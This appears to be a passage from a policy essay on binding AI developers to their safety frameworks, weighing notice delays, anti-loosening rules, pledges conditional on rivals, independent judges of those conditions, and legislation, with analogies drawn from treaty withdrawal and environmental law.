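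A developer might get around a delay by always having notice of a loosening pending. North Korea did something like this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows a country to withdraw after giving three months' notice and a statement of its reasons. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal that June, one day before it was due to take effect. When it decided to leave in January 2003, it claimed that it had to wait only one more day. To prevent this, notices should expire if the developer doesn't use them.

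Another version would hold each model to the framework in force when its training began. This resembles the settlement with Gateway, which kept old data under the old policy. The rule would have prevented Anthropic from narrowing its security standard for a model it was about to release, but it could leave a model subject to tests known to be outdated.

Any delay needs an exception for rules that turn out to be dangerous. The chairs who drafted the EU code wanted a way to update the code itself immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases", according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The delay must also apply to its own repeal, or the developer can delete the delay first and then loosen the framework.

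### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

A veto or delay makes most sense if it applies only to loosening a pledge, because a developer should be able to add a safeguard immediately. The US Clean Water Act has had a rule against loosening since 1987. When a factory renews its permit to discharge waste, the new limits generally cannot be weaker than the old ones. There are exceptions for new information, for technical mistakes in the original permit, and for factories that installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still could not meet the limit. The last exception would suit AI well, because a developer could get relief by showing that it had tried to keep its pledge and could not.

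Two limits on a pollutant are easier to compare than two versions of a safety framework. People could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether OpenAI's 2025 release rule was looser than the one it replaced. Somebody would have to decide whether each change loosened the framework, and a rule restricting such changes would achieve little if the developer made that decision.

Developers may also hesitate to try a safeguard that they can never drop. Suppose a new safeguard is equally likely to gain the developer 4 or lose it 6 in the long run. If the developer can abandon a failure early and lose only 1, it gains 1.5 on average, so it tries the safeguard. Without that option, it would lose 1 on average and wouldn't try it. Letting developers label a safeguard as a trial with an end date would preserve most of the benefit.

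### Pledges that depend on rivals' pledges

Developers that fear falling behind could make their pledges binding only once enough rivals have made the same ones. No company would then be alone in holding back, and each would have a reason to keep its pledge, because withdrawing might release the others from theirs.

The conditions that release developers from their pledges need to be chosen carefully. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each with a 10% chance of loosening its pledge in a given year. If any one departure releases everybody, the arrangement has a 34% chance of collapsing within the year. If it takes two departures, the chance falls to about 5%. The real risk would be higher in both cases, since the pressures that lead one developer to loosen its pledge will probably affect the others.

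Such pledges can also fail to come into force. The European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, and offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never decided that they had, so the 30% target never took effect. The EU's own officials judged whether the condition had been met, and the conditions about competitors in Anthropic's current policy share this weakness, because Anthropic judges them itself. An independent body could make that judgment instead. Companies that agree with each other to hold back products may violate antitrust law, so they would probably need a government's approval.

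A government could go further and put the limits themselves into law, so that a developer's board could not vote to revise them. In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of frontier development.

Embedded evaluators, who would have much the same access as employees, could learn of a planned revision while staff were still debating it. If Anthropic had had them in 2025 and let them speak publicly, people might have known a year earlier that senior staff wanted to withdraw the pause commitment. But access alone would not give evaluators a vote on the company's policy.

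Legislation would transfer the power to amend limits from the developer to lawmakers. Lawmakers face time inconsistency too, like the government that promised never to build dams on a flood plain, and developers would lobby them hardest just as a limit began to bind. But a legislature has to debate and vote in public, which usually takes months. The frameworks impose no such delay, though a badly drafted limit would take just as long to correct.
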